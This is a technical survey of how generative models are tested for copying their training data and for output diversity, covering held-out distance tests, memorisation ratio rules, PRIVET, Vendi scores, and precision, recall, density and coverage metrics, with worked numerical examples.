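Across all four data sets, synthpop, an R package, scored between 58% and 60%, while the other six generators scored between 49.5% and 52.4%. Platzer works for MOSTLY AI, which makes one of those six.

The Gaussian copula has a perfect share of 50.0%, although it is by far the worst generator in the table. Its records are more than twice as far from the training data as real ones are, but they are just as far from the held-out data, so the share doesn't reveal the problem. Platzer and Reutterer therefore report the error in the frequencies alongside the share.

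A share slightly above 50% doesn't show how many of the records are copies. If a fraction c of the records are exact copies and the rest have no bias towards the training half, the share is (1 + c)/2, so a share of 58% would mean that 16% of the records are copies. But it could also mean that all the records are slightly too close and none is a copy. A small number of copies is also hard to detect, because 500 exact copies among 50,000 records would raise the share only to 50.5%, and real held-out records scored that high on one of the four data sets. Platzer and Reutterer regard a share close to 50% as a strong case that the table protects people's privacy, but a measure of average closeness can't establish that.

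The training and held-out sets must be the same size, because a larger set tends to contain closer matches. If 80% of the data is in the training set and 20% is held out, about 80% of a perfect generator's outputs would be closer to the training set. *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging* (2026) starts from such a split and balances the two sets before comparing distances. The three-sample test avoids this problem because it measures both lists of distances to the same training set.

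### Closeness without copying

A generator's outputs can be closer to the training set than fresh real data would be, even if the generator has never used that set. *The Null Is the Hard Part* shows this with 200 training points and 200 held-out points from a ten-dimensional Gaussian. One generator samples from a Gaussian with the same centre but only 0.7 times the spread. It has no access to the training points, so it can't copy them, but its outputs concentrate where the data are densest. Their average distance from the training set is 1.77, compared with 2.14 for the held-out points. This gives a Z of −9.8, which would normally count as overwhelming evidence of copying. Another generator, which copies a fifth of its outputs from the training set, gets only −3.7.

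The concentrated generator is also closer than usual to the held-out points, which distinguishes it from a generator that copies. The study pools the training and held-out points, reassigns the two labels at random, and recalculates the share of outputs whose closest real point is labeled "training". It repeats this 1,999 times and checks how often the random labels give a share at least as high as the true ones. The p-value is 0.91 for the concentrated generator, so there is no sign of copying. For the generator that copies a fifth of its outputs, it is 0.0005, the lowest value possible with that many repetitions. The test is exact if the held-out examples are a random part of the same pool as the training examples.

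The table compares Δ and the share for some imaginary generators. The share assumes equal training and held-out sets.

| Generator | Δ | Share closer to training set |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the real distribution | 0.50 | 50% |
| Replay | 0 | 100% |
| Noise, far from all real data | 1 | 50% |
| 30% replay, 70% noise | 0.70 | 65% |
| 1% replay, 99% perfect | 0.495 | 50.5% |
| New outputs, all of the most typical kinds | below 0.50 | 50% |

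Noisy outputs offset the copies in Δ, so the generator that replays training data 30% of the time appears to underfit. Noise dilutes the effect of copying on the share but doesn't cancel it, because a noisy output is equally likely to be closer to either half.

The same weakness appears in trained networks. *The Null Is the Hard Part* tested 24 image generators that reproduced essentially none of their training images. Z flagged 10 of them as copiers when compared with the normal curve. With random relabelling instead, Z flagged 5, C_T flagged 4 and the nearest-neighbour share flagged 7. An overfitted network does depend on its particular training images even if it reproduces none of them, so these remaining flags are not errors in the usual sense.

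A low truncation threshold keeps BigGAN's outputs near the most typical images of a category, much as samples from the narrow Gaussian stay near its centre. Part of BigGAN's negative C_T may therefore come from a lack of variety, and the experiment can't separate this from copying.

### When the outputs are farther away than real data

Researchers often use a held-out comparison to show that their generator does not copy. In *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced a type of model that produces an image in a single step. They generated ImageNet pictures, used CLIP similarity to match each one to the closest of the 1.28 million training images, and averaged the scores. They did the same for SiT, which generates images in many steps. Guidance strengthens the influence of the requested category on the picture, and setting it to 1.0 turns it off in SiT.

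| Images | Average similarity to closest training image |
|---|---|
| SiT, guidance 1.0 | 0.845 |
| Drifting model, guidance 1.0 | 0.850 |
| SiT, guidance 1.5 | 0.870 |
| Held-out real images | 0.890 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that their model is firmly in the "non-memorizing regime". The figures make wholesale copying very unlikely, because exact copies would score 1, but they are much weaker evidence against copying a small part of the data. If 3% of a generator's outputs were exact copies and the rest averaged 0.845, like SiT's, its overall average would be only 0.850. About 29% would have to be copies for the average to reach the held-out value of 0.890. CLIP also tends to miss copied fragments, as Somepalli and colleagues found, so images that reuse part of a training image might not raise the average at all.

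A lower similarity than the held-out images doesn't show that a generator is good, either. A generator that matched the real distribution perfectly would score about 0.890, and noise would score well below that. The drifting model's images are farther from the training set than real photographs are, which is a sign of underfitting by the logic of the three-sample test. The model's other results show that its images are good, but the similarity score can't show this. Pu and colleagues make the same point about Z, which can be positive because a generator produces original shapes or because it produces bad ones. They compare Z only between models whose outputs match held-out shapes about equally well.

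Their results also include a likely case of copying within one category despite an ordinary overall score. A version of LAS-Diffusion that takes a category as input scored −4.93 on chairs, and many of its chairs were replicas of training shapes. On its entire training set, which includes other categories, it scored 0.46. The two tests divided the shapes into training and held-out sets differently, which may account for some of the difference.

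Rare copies are even harder to detect. *The Null Is the Hard Part* started with a diffusion model that copied nothing and replaced some of its 500 outputs with slightly noisy training images. Z and the nearest-neighbour share did not detect the change reliably until there were 50 copies, a tenth of the outputs. A test that compared how many outputs and how many held-out images were extremely close to a training image detected the change in every trial with 10 copies.

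*Coreset-Induced Conditional Velocity Flow Matching* (2026) addresses this gap with a second check. In an embedding, its generated digits were no closer to the training images than to held-out ones, but the paper acknowledges that this comparison could miss a few copies. It therefore also searched for outputs that matched a training image almost pixel for pixel, and found none. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) goes further and estimates the fraction of outputs that are copies, which requires a rule for deciding whether an output counts as a copy.

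## When is a single output a copy?

Research on diffusion models often settles this question with two distances instead of one. The rule goes back to work by Yoon and colleagues in 2023. As Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference*, state it, an output y is a copy if

‖y − x₍₁₎‖² ≤ c · ‖y − x₍₂₎‖²

Here x₍₁₎ is the closest training example, x₍₂₎ is the second closest, and c is a threshold between 0 and 1 that the evaluator fixes in advance. The memorisation ratio is the share of outputs that satisfy the inequality. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) uses unsquared distances and requires the distance to x₍₁₎ to be less than a third of the distance to x₍₂₎, which is equivalent to c = 1/9.

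The table applies the rule to five invented outputs.

| Output | Distance to closest | Distance to second closest | Ratio of squares | Copy at c = 1/9? | Copy at c = 1/4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 0.06 | yes | yes |
| B | 3 | 8 | 0.14 | no | yes |
| C | 7 | 8 | 0.77 | no | no |
| D | 30 | 31 | 0.94 | no | no |
| E | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | no | no |

The memorisation ratio is 20% at c = 1/9 and 40% at c = 1/4. C is an ordinary new output, and D is noise, which is about equally far from everything. E is as close to its source as A is, but the training set contains that source twice.

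Two distances are used because of how a diffusion model copies. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wright, 2026) shows that a model with a perfect training score would pull a half-finished image towards a weighted average of the training images, with each weight proportional to exp(−distance²/2σ²), where σ is the noise level at that step. If a half-finished image is at distances of 8 and 8.5 from two training images, the closer one has about 2.8 times the weight of the other at σ = 2, and about 15 million times at σ = 0.5. One training image therefore dominates the last steps, and the output lands on it while remaining at an ordinary distance from the others.

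### Duplicates and outliers

The rule fails on output E because the training set contains duplicates. Output E is a near-perfect copy of a photograph that appears twice in the set, so it is equally close to both versions and its ratio is 1, the same as for an output with no source.

This is a serious gap because duplicated images are among the most likely to be copied. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari and colleagues, 2025) lists duplication and highly specific labels among the known causes of copying. According to Zhou and colleagues, images that diffusion models copy are typically either repeated in the training data or far from the other training images.

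Evaluators can remove duplicates before they apply the rule, although near-duplicates, such as two crops of one photograph, are harder to find. They can also replace the second distance with the average distance to the K closest training examples, as some definitions do. Suppose K is 50, and E has two neighbours at a distance of 2 and 48 at a distance of 8. The average is 7.76 and the unsquared ratio is 0.26, so E counts as a copy at a threshold of 1/3. If the training set contains the photograph 40 times, the average drops to 3.2 and the ratio rises to 0.63, so the rule misses the copy again.

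For isolated examples, the rule has the opposite problem and can label too many outputs as copies. If two training images are 10 apart, an output on the line between them counts as a copy of the first when it is within 2.5 of it. If they are 100 apart, the limit is 25. An output can therefore count as a copy of an unusual photograph at a distance that would be too large in a crowded part of the data.

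### The threshold, the space and the baseline

Even a perfect generator produces some outputs that the rule flags. Consider a ball centered on a new output, with a radius equal to the distance to the second-closest training example. If the data are spread evenly at that scale, the closest example is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. The chance that it lies within a third of the radius is (1/3)^d, where d is the number of directions in which the data vary locally. If the rule flags outputs whose ratio of squared distances is below c, the expected share of flagged outputs is c^(d/2), whatever the size of the training set.

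| Directions of variation | c = 1/9 | c = 1/4 | c = 4/9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 25% | 44% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 3.1% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 0.1% | 1.7% |

A memorisation ratio of 11% would therefore not be evidence of copying for points in the plane, such as the "moons", but would be strong evidence of it for photographs, which vary in many more directions. Real data are never spread quite evenly, so a measured baseline is safer than this formula.

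One way to measure it is to train a second model on different examples from the same source and count how many of its outputs the rule flags as copies of the first model's training set. Those flags can't be due to copying, unless the two sets share images. Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, prove a bound that makes this comparison precise. It holds for any rule that marks outputs as copies of a given training set:

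share flagged ≤ baseline share + √(1 − exp(−I))

Both shares are averages over random training sets. The baseline comes from the pooled outputs of models trained on independent draws, and I is the information that one output carries about which model produced it. The bound is loose, since it allows an excess of up to 10 percentage points over the baseline even when I is only 0.01 nats. But it shows that a model can't exceed the baseline if its outputs carry no information about its particular training set.

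The choice of embedding space can matter more than the threshold. Pu and colleagues trained an image generator on 50,000 pictures of 3D objects and computed the three-sample z-score. It was 8.58 with DINOv2 embeddings and −8.71 with SSCD embeddings, so the same model looked either clearly original or heavily overfitted, depending on the embedding. When they prompted the model with training captions, the training picture closest to the output in SSCD space was the one the caption described 68% of the time, which makes the SSCD score more believable.

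The ratio rule uses the same distances, so it has the same problem. In pixel space, for example, it can miss a copy shifted by a few pixels. It also misses a stored image with enough noise added, because the noise increases both distances by similar amounts.

### Other ways to define a copy

A simpler rule uses only the distance from an output to its closest training example. The evaluator measures how far each training example is from its closest neighbour in the training set, finds the value that 5% of these distances fall below, and counts any output closer than that to a training example as a copy. If this cut-off were 3 in the example above, both A and E would count as copies, so the rule still works when there are a few duplicates. About 5% of a perfect generator's outputs should fall below the cut-off, which gives a baseline for comparison.

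A single cut-off applies to all of the data, and the densest regions largely determine it. The rule therefore flags new outputs in those regions as copies and misses slightly altered copies of isolated examples. If more than 5% of the training examples have an exact duplicate, the cut-off is zero and only exact matches can count as copies.

In *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri define copying by frequency instead of distance alone. Take a ball B centred on a training example. Let p(B) be the probability that a real example falls inside it and q(B) the probability that an output does. Every output in the ball is a copy of that example if

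q(B) ≥ λ · p(B)  and  p(B) ≤ γ

The evaluator chooses both thresholds. λ is greater than 1 and sets how strongly the generator must over-represent the ball, while γ limits how much of the real data the ball may contain. Suppose λ is 10 and γ is 0.1%. If a ball around one handwritten digit holds 0.02% of real digits and 0.4% of the outputs, the generator over-represents it by a factor of 20 and the ball contains less real data than γ allows, so all the outputs inside count as copies. Without γ, a generator that reproduced one example very often would also over-represent much larger balls around it, and outputs that barely resemble the example would count as copies too.

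The copy rate is the share of outputs that copy a training example. It is 1 for a generator that only replays training examples and 0 for one that matches the real distribution. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give the example of a generator that returns training points from the "moons" dataset 40% of the time and badly blurred points otherwise. The three-sample test misses these copies, but the copy rate is 40%.

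Estimating the rate is difficult because the evaluator can draw as many outputs as needed but has only the training set to represent the real data. A ball small enough to reveal copying may contain no training example except the one at its centre. The proposed algorithm therefore counts the examples in a larger ball and scales the result down. If the data vary in three directions and a ball holds 1% of them, a ball with half the radius should hold about an eighth as many, or 0.125%. This works only if the data are smooth at small scales, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that without a condition like this, the number of examples needed has no upper limit.

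The definition has its own weaknesses. A generator that applied a colour filter to its training photographs would have a copy rate near zero, because the filtered images are far from the originals in pixel space. The definition can also flag outputs that copy nothing. A generator that evenly covers only a twentieth of the data over-represents every small ball there by a factor of 20. With λ = 10, its outputs would count as copies wherever a training example is near enough.

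Ross and colleagues distinguish copying caused by overfitting from copying caused by the data distribution itself, which is not the generator's error. Suppose that real pictures with a certain caption nearly always show the same logo. A perfect generator would draw that logo too. The logo's owner might object, but the copy rate would not count it, because the logo is just as common in the real data, and the ratio rule would not flag it, because the training set contains many near-identical versions.

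### PRIVET

Szatkownik, Decelle and colleagues (2025), in *PRIVET*, score each output by how improbable its closeness to the training set is. They measure the distance from each training example to its closest neighbour in the set and fit a curve to the smallest of these distances. The shape of the curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. In one of the two forms they use, the probability that a new real example lies within distance u of the training set is

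F(u) = 1 − exp(−A · u^α)

where A and α come from the fit. They then sort the M outputs by their distance to the training set. The score π of the output in position r is the probability that at least r of M new real examples would lie as close as that output does.

How unusual an output is depends on its rank by distance. Suppose there are 1,000 outputs and F(u) is 0.0001 at some very small distance u. The chance that at least one of 1,000 real examples would come that close is about 10%, so a single output at this distance is unremarkable. If five outputs are that close, the probability for the fifth is the chance that at least five real examples would come that close, which is about 8 in 100 million.

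Szatkownik and colleagues repeat the calculation with a held-out set and take the base-10 logarithm of the training probability divided by the held-out probability. If the fifth output's held-out probability is 0.3, its final score is −6.6. They typically flag scores below −3, meaning the output's closeness to the training set is more than a thousand times less probable than its closeness to the held-out set. If a generator produces only the most typical kinds of output, those outputs are unusually close to both sets, so both probabilities are similarly low and the score stays near zero.

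Like the other rules, PRIVET depends on the chosen distance. Szatkownik and colleagues found that existing image embeddings don't give meaningful distances for near-duplicate pictures. They treat a low score as evidence of a leak, but not an ordinary score as proof of safety. Their fits also show why an overall average can mislead. For a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, the distances between outputs and training images never matched the distances among training images during training, because the model had begun to overfit some regions while still underfitting others.

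### Training-set size and training time

Two 2023 papers, one by Yoon and colleagues and one by Gu and colleagues, found that diffusion models copy when the training set is small enough and produce new images when it is larger. Later work has measured how this change depends on how long the model is trained.

Bonnaire and colleagues trained models with about four million parameters on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale face photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. At 40 points during training, they generated 10,000 images and applied the ratio rule in pixel space. Image quality, measured by Fréchet distance, was best after about 100,000 training steps regardless of the number of photographs. Copying began after about 300 steps for each photograph in the training set.

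With 1,024 photographs, the rule flagged 0% of the outputs after 190,000 training steps and 47.2% after 1.62 million. The data, the model and the threshold were the same both times, so nearly all of the later flags must come from the extra training. The two rates also imply that, with fewer than about 330 photographs, copying begins before quality peaks.

When Bonnaire and colleagues used every photograph at every step, the onset of copying was still proportional to the size of the set. This rules out the explanation that a model trained for a fixed number of steps copies later only because it sees each photograph less often when there are more of them. In a simplified model that they could solve mathematically, training first produces a smooth function that depends little on the particular examples. The sharp details that lead to copying take much longer to learn, and the delay grows with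 the number of examples. They also checked that the proportional growth doesn't depend on the threshold of 1/3, although the copied fraction must, as the five invented outputs show.

Marion and Wu obtained similar results for CIFAR-10 with a different rule, counting an output as a copy if its SSCD similarity to some training image was above 0.6. This rule avoids the problem with duplicates. They varied the training set from 2,048 to 16,384 images and the model from 3 million to 201 million parameters. The time until copying began was again proportional to the number of images, and copying then increased more slowly with larger sets. Larger models began to copy sooner but reached better quality before that point.

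In Pai and colleagues' experiments with ImageNet, models changed gradually from copying to producing new images as the training set grew. The researchers trained models on 10 to 100,000 photographs, and the transition spanned a more than tenfold range of training-set sizes. They explain this by assuming that a model stops memorising different parts of the data at different sizes of training set. The midpoint of the range rose roughly in proportion to the width of the network. Models trained on slightly more photographs than the midpoint produced new but blurred images, and quality kept improving with more training data.

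The design of the network can also prevent copying. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (Bechara, Neogi and colleagues, 2026) studied diffusion models that work with a small set of symbols instead of continuous pixel values. In every run of the exact optimum of the training objective, over 98.8% of the symbols matched the closest training example. A network that uses only a small window around each position can't reach that optimum. The best it can do is match each window to similar patches from anywhere in the training set, which produces new combinations of familiar pieces. The ratio rule would normally not count such an image as a copy, because the rule compares whole outputs.

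### Captions, guidance and 3D shapes

Pu and colleagues measured copying in 3D shapes with the three-sample z-score and light field distance, using 2,500 generated and 2,500 held-out shapes. They trained the same model on sets of different sizes from 16 categories. The last column converts each z-score into Δ, which is 0.5 for a perfect generator.

| Training shapes | z-score | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −44.08 | 0.14 |
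| 5,000 | −37.57 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | −32.97 | 0.23 |
| 25,000 | −22.55 | 0.32 |
| 50,000 | −3.12 | 0.47 |

Larger models copied more here too. With 50,000 shapes, the z-score was −3.12 for a model with 323 million parameters and −12.84 for one with 1.5 billion. A model with 80 million parameters scored 6.29, but its shapes were poor.

More detailed conditions also increased copying. Pu and colleagues trained models on captions that averaged about 2, 10 or 55 words, and the z-score fell as the captions grew longer. It also fell when they replaced six broad categories with 16 specific ones. A detailed caption may fit only one training shape, which makes it easy for the model to link the two. The tests used captions from the training set, so the scores may overstate copying for users who write their own.

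Copying was low without guidance towards the caption, strongest at a guidance scale of 3, and weaker again at higher scales. For "table lamp with conical lampshade and cylindrical base", the light field distance to the closest training shape was 3,482 without guidance, 1,076 at a scale of 3 and 4,202 at a scale of 5. At 3 the model reproduced the training lamp, while at higher scales it tended to generate only part of what the caption described, such as the base. A model that took categories instead of captions copied most at a scale of 7.

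In experiments with 3D shapes, spreading the same 50,000 shapes over 100 categories instead of 16 slightly increased copying, from a score of −3.12 to −5.60 (lower means more copying). Gu and colleagues had found the opposite for images, but they used at most 2,000. Training on rotated shapes reduced copying to −1.66 at similar quality, but took 350,000 steps instead of 200,000.

Published generators trained on a single category often produced replicas, while newer ones trained on large collections scored near zero. Three sizes of Trellis, a generator trained on 500,000 shapes, scored −0.67, −1.57 and −2.19, and the largest scored lowest. Each of these scores comes from only 100 outputs, so the differences between them are weak evidence.

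### Is the question already answered?

Marion and Wu argue that researchers now largely know why diffusion models in practical use rarely copy. The training time before copying begins grows in proportion to the size of the training set, so with millions of images, training stops long before copying starts. They want researchers to study what a model learns before it begins to copy, and how novelty and fidelity emerge together.

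Their strongest evidence is that the usual measures can't distinguish new pictures from copies. Throughout training on CIFAR-10, the Fréchet distance from the outputs to the training images was almost the same as the distance to the test images, even as the model went from generating new pictures to copying. The loss on test images did show when copying began, but it is a poor guide to how good the pictures look. They conclude that researchers still need a measure that is sensitive to copying and reliable for high-resolution images.

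The argument is persuasive for a typical training image, but less so for an exceptional one. The proportional rule describes when a model begins to copy a training set in which each image appears about once, but large collections also contain images that appear hundreds of times or have captions that fit nothing else. Somepalli and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion produced recognisable copies despite its enormous training set. Even when the proportional rule predicts almost no copying on average, a model may still copy those few images, and the ratio rule is poorly suited to finding copies that come from duplicates.

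## How varied are the outputs?

A generator that returned the same new picture ten thousand times could pass every test for copying, because that picture might be as far from the training set as a held-out real picture. Diversity measures can detect this fault because they compare outputs with one another.

### Four measures

The simplest measure is the number of distinct outputs divided by the total number of outputs. It only detects exact repeats, so a thousand pictures that each differ from the others by one pixel would score 100%.

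The mean pairwise distance is the average distance between two outputs. For n outputs, it is

D = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ dᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs. If the distance is one minus the cosine similarity, D is the diversity score that Alswaidan and Varner used for handwritten 3s.

A cluster count groups outputs whose similarity exceeds a set threshold and counts the groups. For proteins, *LineageFlow* sets the threshold at 80% sequence identity. The count can range from one cluster at a very low threshold to nearly one per output at a very high threshold.

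The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from ecology, estimates how many different outputs the set effectively contains. The calculation has three steps:

1. Fill an n × n table K with the similarity of every pair of outputs, with 1 for an output compared with itself.
2. Divide the table by n and find its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ. For a suitable similarity, such as cosine similarity, they are never negative and they add up to 1, much like the shares of species in a forest.
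3. Take the exponential of their entropy: exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The score is 1 if all the outputs are the same and n if they have nothing in common.

Suppose a generator makes ten outputs that fall into two tight groups of five. Outputs in the same group have a similarity of 0.99, and outputs in different groups have a similarity of 0. Of the 45 pairs, 25 have one output from each group and a distance of 1, and 20 lie within a group and have a distance of 0.01, so the mean pairwise distance is 25.2/45, or 0.56. The similarity table K, divided by 10, has two eigenvalues of 0.496 and eight of 0.001, which gives a Vendi score of 2.1.

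| Ten outputs | Share distinct | Mean pairwise distance | Clusters at 0.8 similarity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 10% | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Two tight groups of five | 100% | 0.56 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Every pair has similarity 0.44 | 100% | 0.56 | 10 | 6.1 |
| Every pair has similarity 0 | 100% | 1 | 10 | 10.0 |

The mean distance is the same for the two groups as for ten outputs that all differ moderately. A thousand outputs split equally between two groups would still have a mean distance of about 0.5, because about half of all pairs contain one output from each group.

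Friedman and Dieng found this fault in real molecule generators. They compared 2,500 molecules from each of several models and found that a hidden Markov model, an older statistical method, was among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but the least diverse by Vendi score. Its output contained many clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules.

The Vendi score also depends on how evenly the outputs are spread. If 90 outputs are of one kind and 10 are of an entirely different kind, a cluster count gives 2 and the Vendi score is 1.38. *Cousins of the Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score with a setting q, and a higher q gives rare kinds less weight. The ordinary score has q = 1, and at q = 2 the same outputs score 1.22.

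### Which measure to trust

Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, show that a repetitive set can even have a higher mean distance than a varied one. They placed 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. When they put four points at each corner, the mean distance was 0.91, the highest possible. When they spread the points over the square, it was 0.71.

They propose that a diversity measure should rise whenever any distance between two items grows, fall when a duplicate replaces a distinct item, and not jump when the distances change slightly. None of the fourteen existing measures they checked meets all three requirements. Mean distance fails the second, the share of distinct outputs fails the first and third, and the Vendi score fails the first two. In one of their examples, three points lie on a circle, and the Vendi score falls from 1.941 to 1.916 when the third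 moves away from the other two. The score falls because the third point is moving towards the spot opposite the first, and the eigenvalue calculation counts opposite points as lying along the same line.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova built two measures that meet all three requirements, but both take impractically long to compute for large sets. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (Ban, Roh and colleagues, 2026) gives a faster one for points in Euclidean space. It puts a hill of volume 1 over each output and measures the total volume they occupy, counting any overlap once. Two outputs at distance r score 1 + r/√(r² + 4σ²), where σ is the width of the hills, so the score is 1 if they coincide and approaches 2 as they move apart. Exact calculation is practical in up to three dimensions, and a randomised method gives a close estimate in more. Finding a faster measure that meets the requirements is still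 an open problem for distances that don't come from points in Euclidean space.

A measure fails a requirement if even one counterexample exists, but counterexamples may be rare in practice. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested whether 21 measures correctly ranked sets of 10,000 items that differed only in the number of kinds, how evenly the items were spread among them, or how far apart the kinds were. On sentences from Wikipedia, the average rank correlation was 0.88 for the best measure, Graph Entropy, which summarises a graph built over the embeddings, and 0.77 for the Vendi score. Mean distance did much worse, with about half the correlation it had on simulated data, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. The result partly reflects the embedding, however, since mean distance was weak on the number and evenness of kinds with one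 text embedding and reasonable on both with another.

### Compare with real data

A higher diversity score isn't always better. Friedman and Dieng note that random noise can have a high Vendi score. For 150 outputs of noise in 784 dimensions, the score would be about 136 out of a maximum of 150. Replaying training examples scores about as high as the training data. A diversity score is therefore more useful when compared with the score for the same number of real examples.

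Friedman and Dieng made this comparison for several image generators. On CIFAR-10, the real photographs scored 19.5, a diffusion model 16.9 and a variational autoencoder 12.9. Across four image collections, no generator they tested scored as high as the real data. They also tested two adversarial networks on pictures that combine three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. Both networks produced all 1,000, but their Vendi scores were 747 and 867, compared with 944 for the real pictures.

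In *LineageFlow*, the 1,024 generated proteins formed 587 clusters and held-out natural proteins formed 806. As with the novelty scores, only sequences with a confidently predicted structure count. The natural proteins had higher average confidence, so more of them were probably counted, which affects the comparison. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) instead builds a quality score for each item into the diversity score.

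A generator's outputs can be as diverse as the real data and still leave out part of it. For example, a generator of pet pictures may draw only cats, yet those cats may differ from one another as much as real pets do. An evaluator has to compare the outputs directly with real examples to find out whether dogs are missing.

### Precision, recall, density and coverage

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, made this comparison by drawing a ball around every example. Precision is the share of outputs that fall in the region of real data, and recall is the share of real examples that fall in the region of the outputs. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, later proposed density to replace precision and coverage to replace recall. All four start the same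 way:

1. Embed the real examples and the outputs.
2. Around each real example, draw a ball that just reaches its k-th nearest real neighbour.
3. For precision, count the share of outputs inside at least one ball.
4. For density, count how many balls each output is in, average the counts and divide by k.
5. For coverage, count the share of balls that contain at least one output.
6. For recall, draw the balls around the outputs instead and count the share of real examples inside at least one.

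Suppose the real examples are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 on a line, the outputs are at −9, 6, 7, 8 and 14, and k = 2. The outputs are poor, since each is at least 2 away from the nearest real example, while most real examples are 1 away from another.

| Real example | Radius | Ball | Outputs inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 to 2 | none |
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 | none |
| 3 | 2 | 1 to 5 | none |
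| 10 | 8 | 2 to 18 | 6, 7, 8, 14 |

Precision is 80%, because the isolated real example at 10 has a large ball that contains four of the five outputs. Density is 4/(2 × 5), or 0.4, because each of those four outputs is in only one real example's ball. Recall is 100%, because the stray output at −9 has a ball of radius 16 that contains the real examples from 0 to 3, and the ball around the output at 14 contains the one at 10. Coverage is 20%, because only one of the five real examples' balls contains an output. Naeem and colleagues designed density and coverage to correct the sensitivity of precision and recall to outliers.

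Density and coverage also have known values for a perfect generator. Expected density is 1. A real example is uncovered only if its k nearest neighbours, among real examples and outputs together, are all real. With large and equal numbers of each, each neighbour has about a 1/2 chance of being real, so expected coverage is about 1 − 1/2ᵏ. Naeem and colleagues recommend k = 5 with 10,000 examples of each kind, which gives 96.9%. Precision and recall have no such formula, and their values for a perfect generator depend on the data.

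Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used k = 3 with 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images. They tested StyleGAN, a face generator, while varying truncation, the setting that trades variety for quality. At full truncation, recall was zero and precision was high. As they relaxed truncation, precision fell and recall rose, as expected. BigGAN had very low recall for lemons and broccoli, although its Fréchet distance for both was quite good.

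*A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) shows that several of these scores are the endpoints of curves showing the trade-off between precision and recall, so each one leaves out the middle of the curve.

### Are all of these metrics flawed?

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that every current metric of this kind is flawed. They tested six pairs, each with one metric for fidelity and one for diversity. Besides the two pairs above, they included:

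- integrated α-precision and β-recall, which first use a neural network to pack the data into a single ball
- precision cover and recall cover, which ignore regions where examples are very rare
- symmetric precision and recall, which take the lower of two versions of each score
- probabilistic precision and recall, which replace "inside or outside" with a probability

They tested each metric with 15 checks on artificial data for which they knew how a good metric should behave. Each check had one or more pass criteria, for a total of 30, such as whether the score moved in the right direction or came close to 0 or 1 when it should.

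| Pair | Failures, fidelity metric | Failures, diversity metric |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall | 19 | 21 |
| Density and coverage | 12 | 17 |
| Integrated α-precision and β-recall | 19 | 21 |
| Precision cover and recall cover | 20 | 17 |
| Symmetric precision and recall | 20 | 21 |
| Probabilistic precision and recall | 17 | 20 |

There were 224 failures out of 360. In the easiest check, a bell-shaped cloud of outputs moves across an identical cloud of real data. All twelve metrics rose and fell as they should, but only density, coverage and the two cover metrics came close to 1 when the clouds coincided and to 0 when they were far apart. Adding one outlier made precision, recall and symmetric precision change incorrectly.

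No metric reliably detected a large difference in one dimension among many identical ones, because the other dimensions contribute most of the distance. None reliably distinguished whole numbers from continuous ones, although most of these failures occurred only when the rounding was very fine. When real data and outputs filled two cubes that shared a fifth of their volume, none gave a score close to the correct 0.2. This check is hard because, in 64 dimensions, cubes with that overlap are offset by only about 2.5% of a side in each direction, so points in one are close to points in the other.

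All six diversity metrics also failed to respond correctly when a single broad cloud of outputs replaced two separate clusters of real data.

Räisä and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that artificial data are unrealistic. They reply that simple data isolate one fault at a time and have a known correct answer, and that a metric that fails on them is unlikely to work on more complex data. This argument is weaker for faults that may be absent from a particular data set, and in the StyleGAN experiment precision and recall behaved sensibly on real images. The second objection is that some checks may be irrelevant or badly designed. They reply that every metric fails so many checks that removing a few would not make any metric reliable. The third is that an imperfect metric can still be useful. They agree, but say that users need to know which faults could affect their own data.

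A metric fails a criterion if it fails in any variation, for example in 64 dimensions but not in 1 or 8, and several criteria reuse the same data, so the failure counts are not error rates. "All" also excludes metrics that produce a curve and a pair that took too long to run, which Räisä and colleagues left out. They also did not test the repaired versions in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025), which limit the radii of the balls.

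They advise using the metrics to compare generators, not to decide whether one is good. In one 64-dimensional check, for example, the best possible integrated α-precision was about 0.5, a score that indicated bad outputs in fewer dimensions. They also suggest checking how the size of the real data set affects the scores, because every metric was sensitive to it.

### A varied copier

None of these measures detects copying. Suppose a training set contains 10,000 varied photographs and a generator replays 10,000 random draws from it. Its Vendi score and mean pairwise distance will be close to those of the training set. If the training set is also the reference, as it often is, replay beats a perfect generator. With k = 5, the expected scores are:

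| Score | Perfect generator | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | depends on the data | 100% |
| Density | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Coverage | 96.9% | 99.8% |

Each replayed photograph is at the centre of its own ball and, on average, inside five others, so density is 6/5. A photograph is uncovered only if the 10,000 draws include neither it nor any of its five nearest neighbours, which happens about 0.25% of the time.

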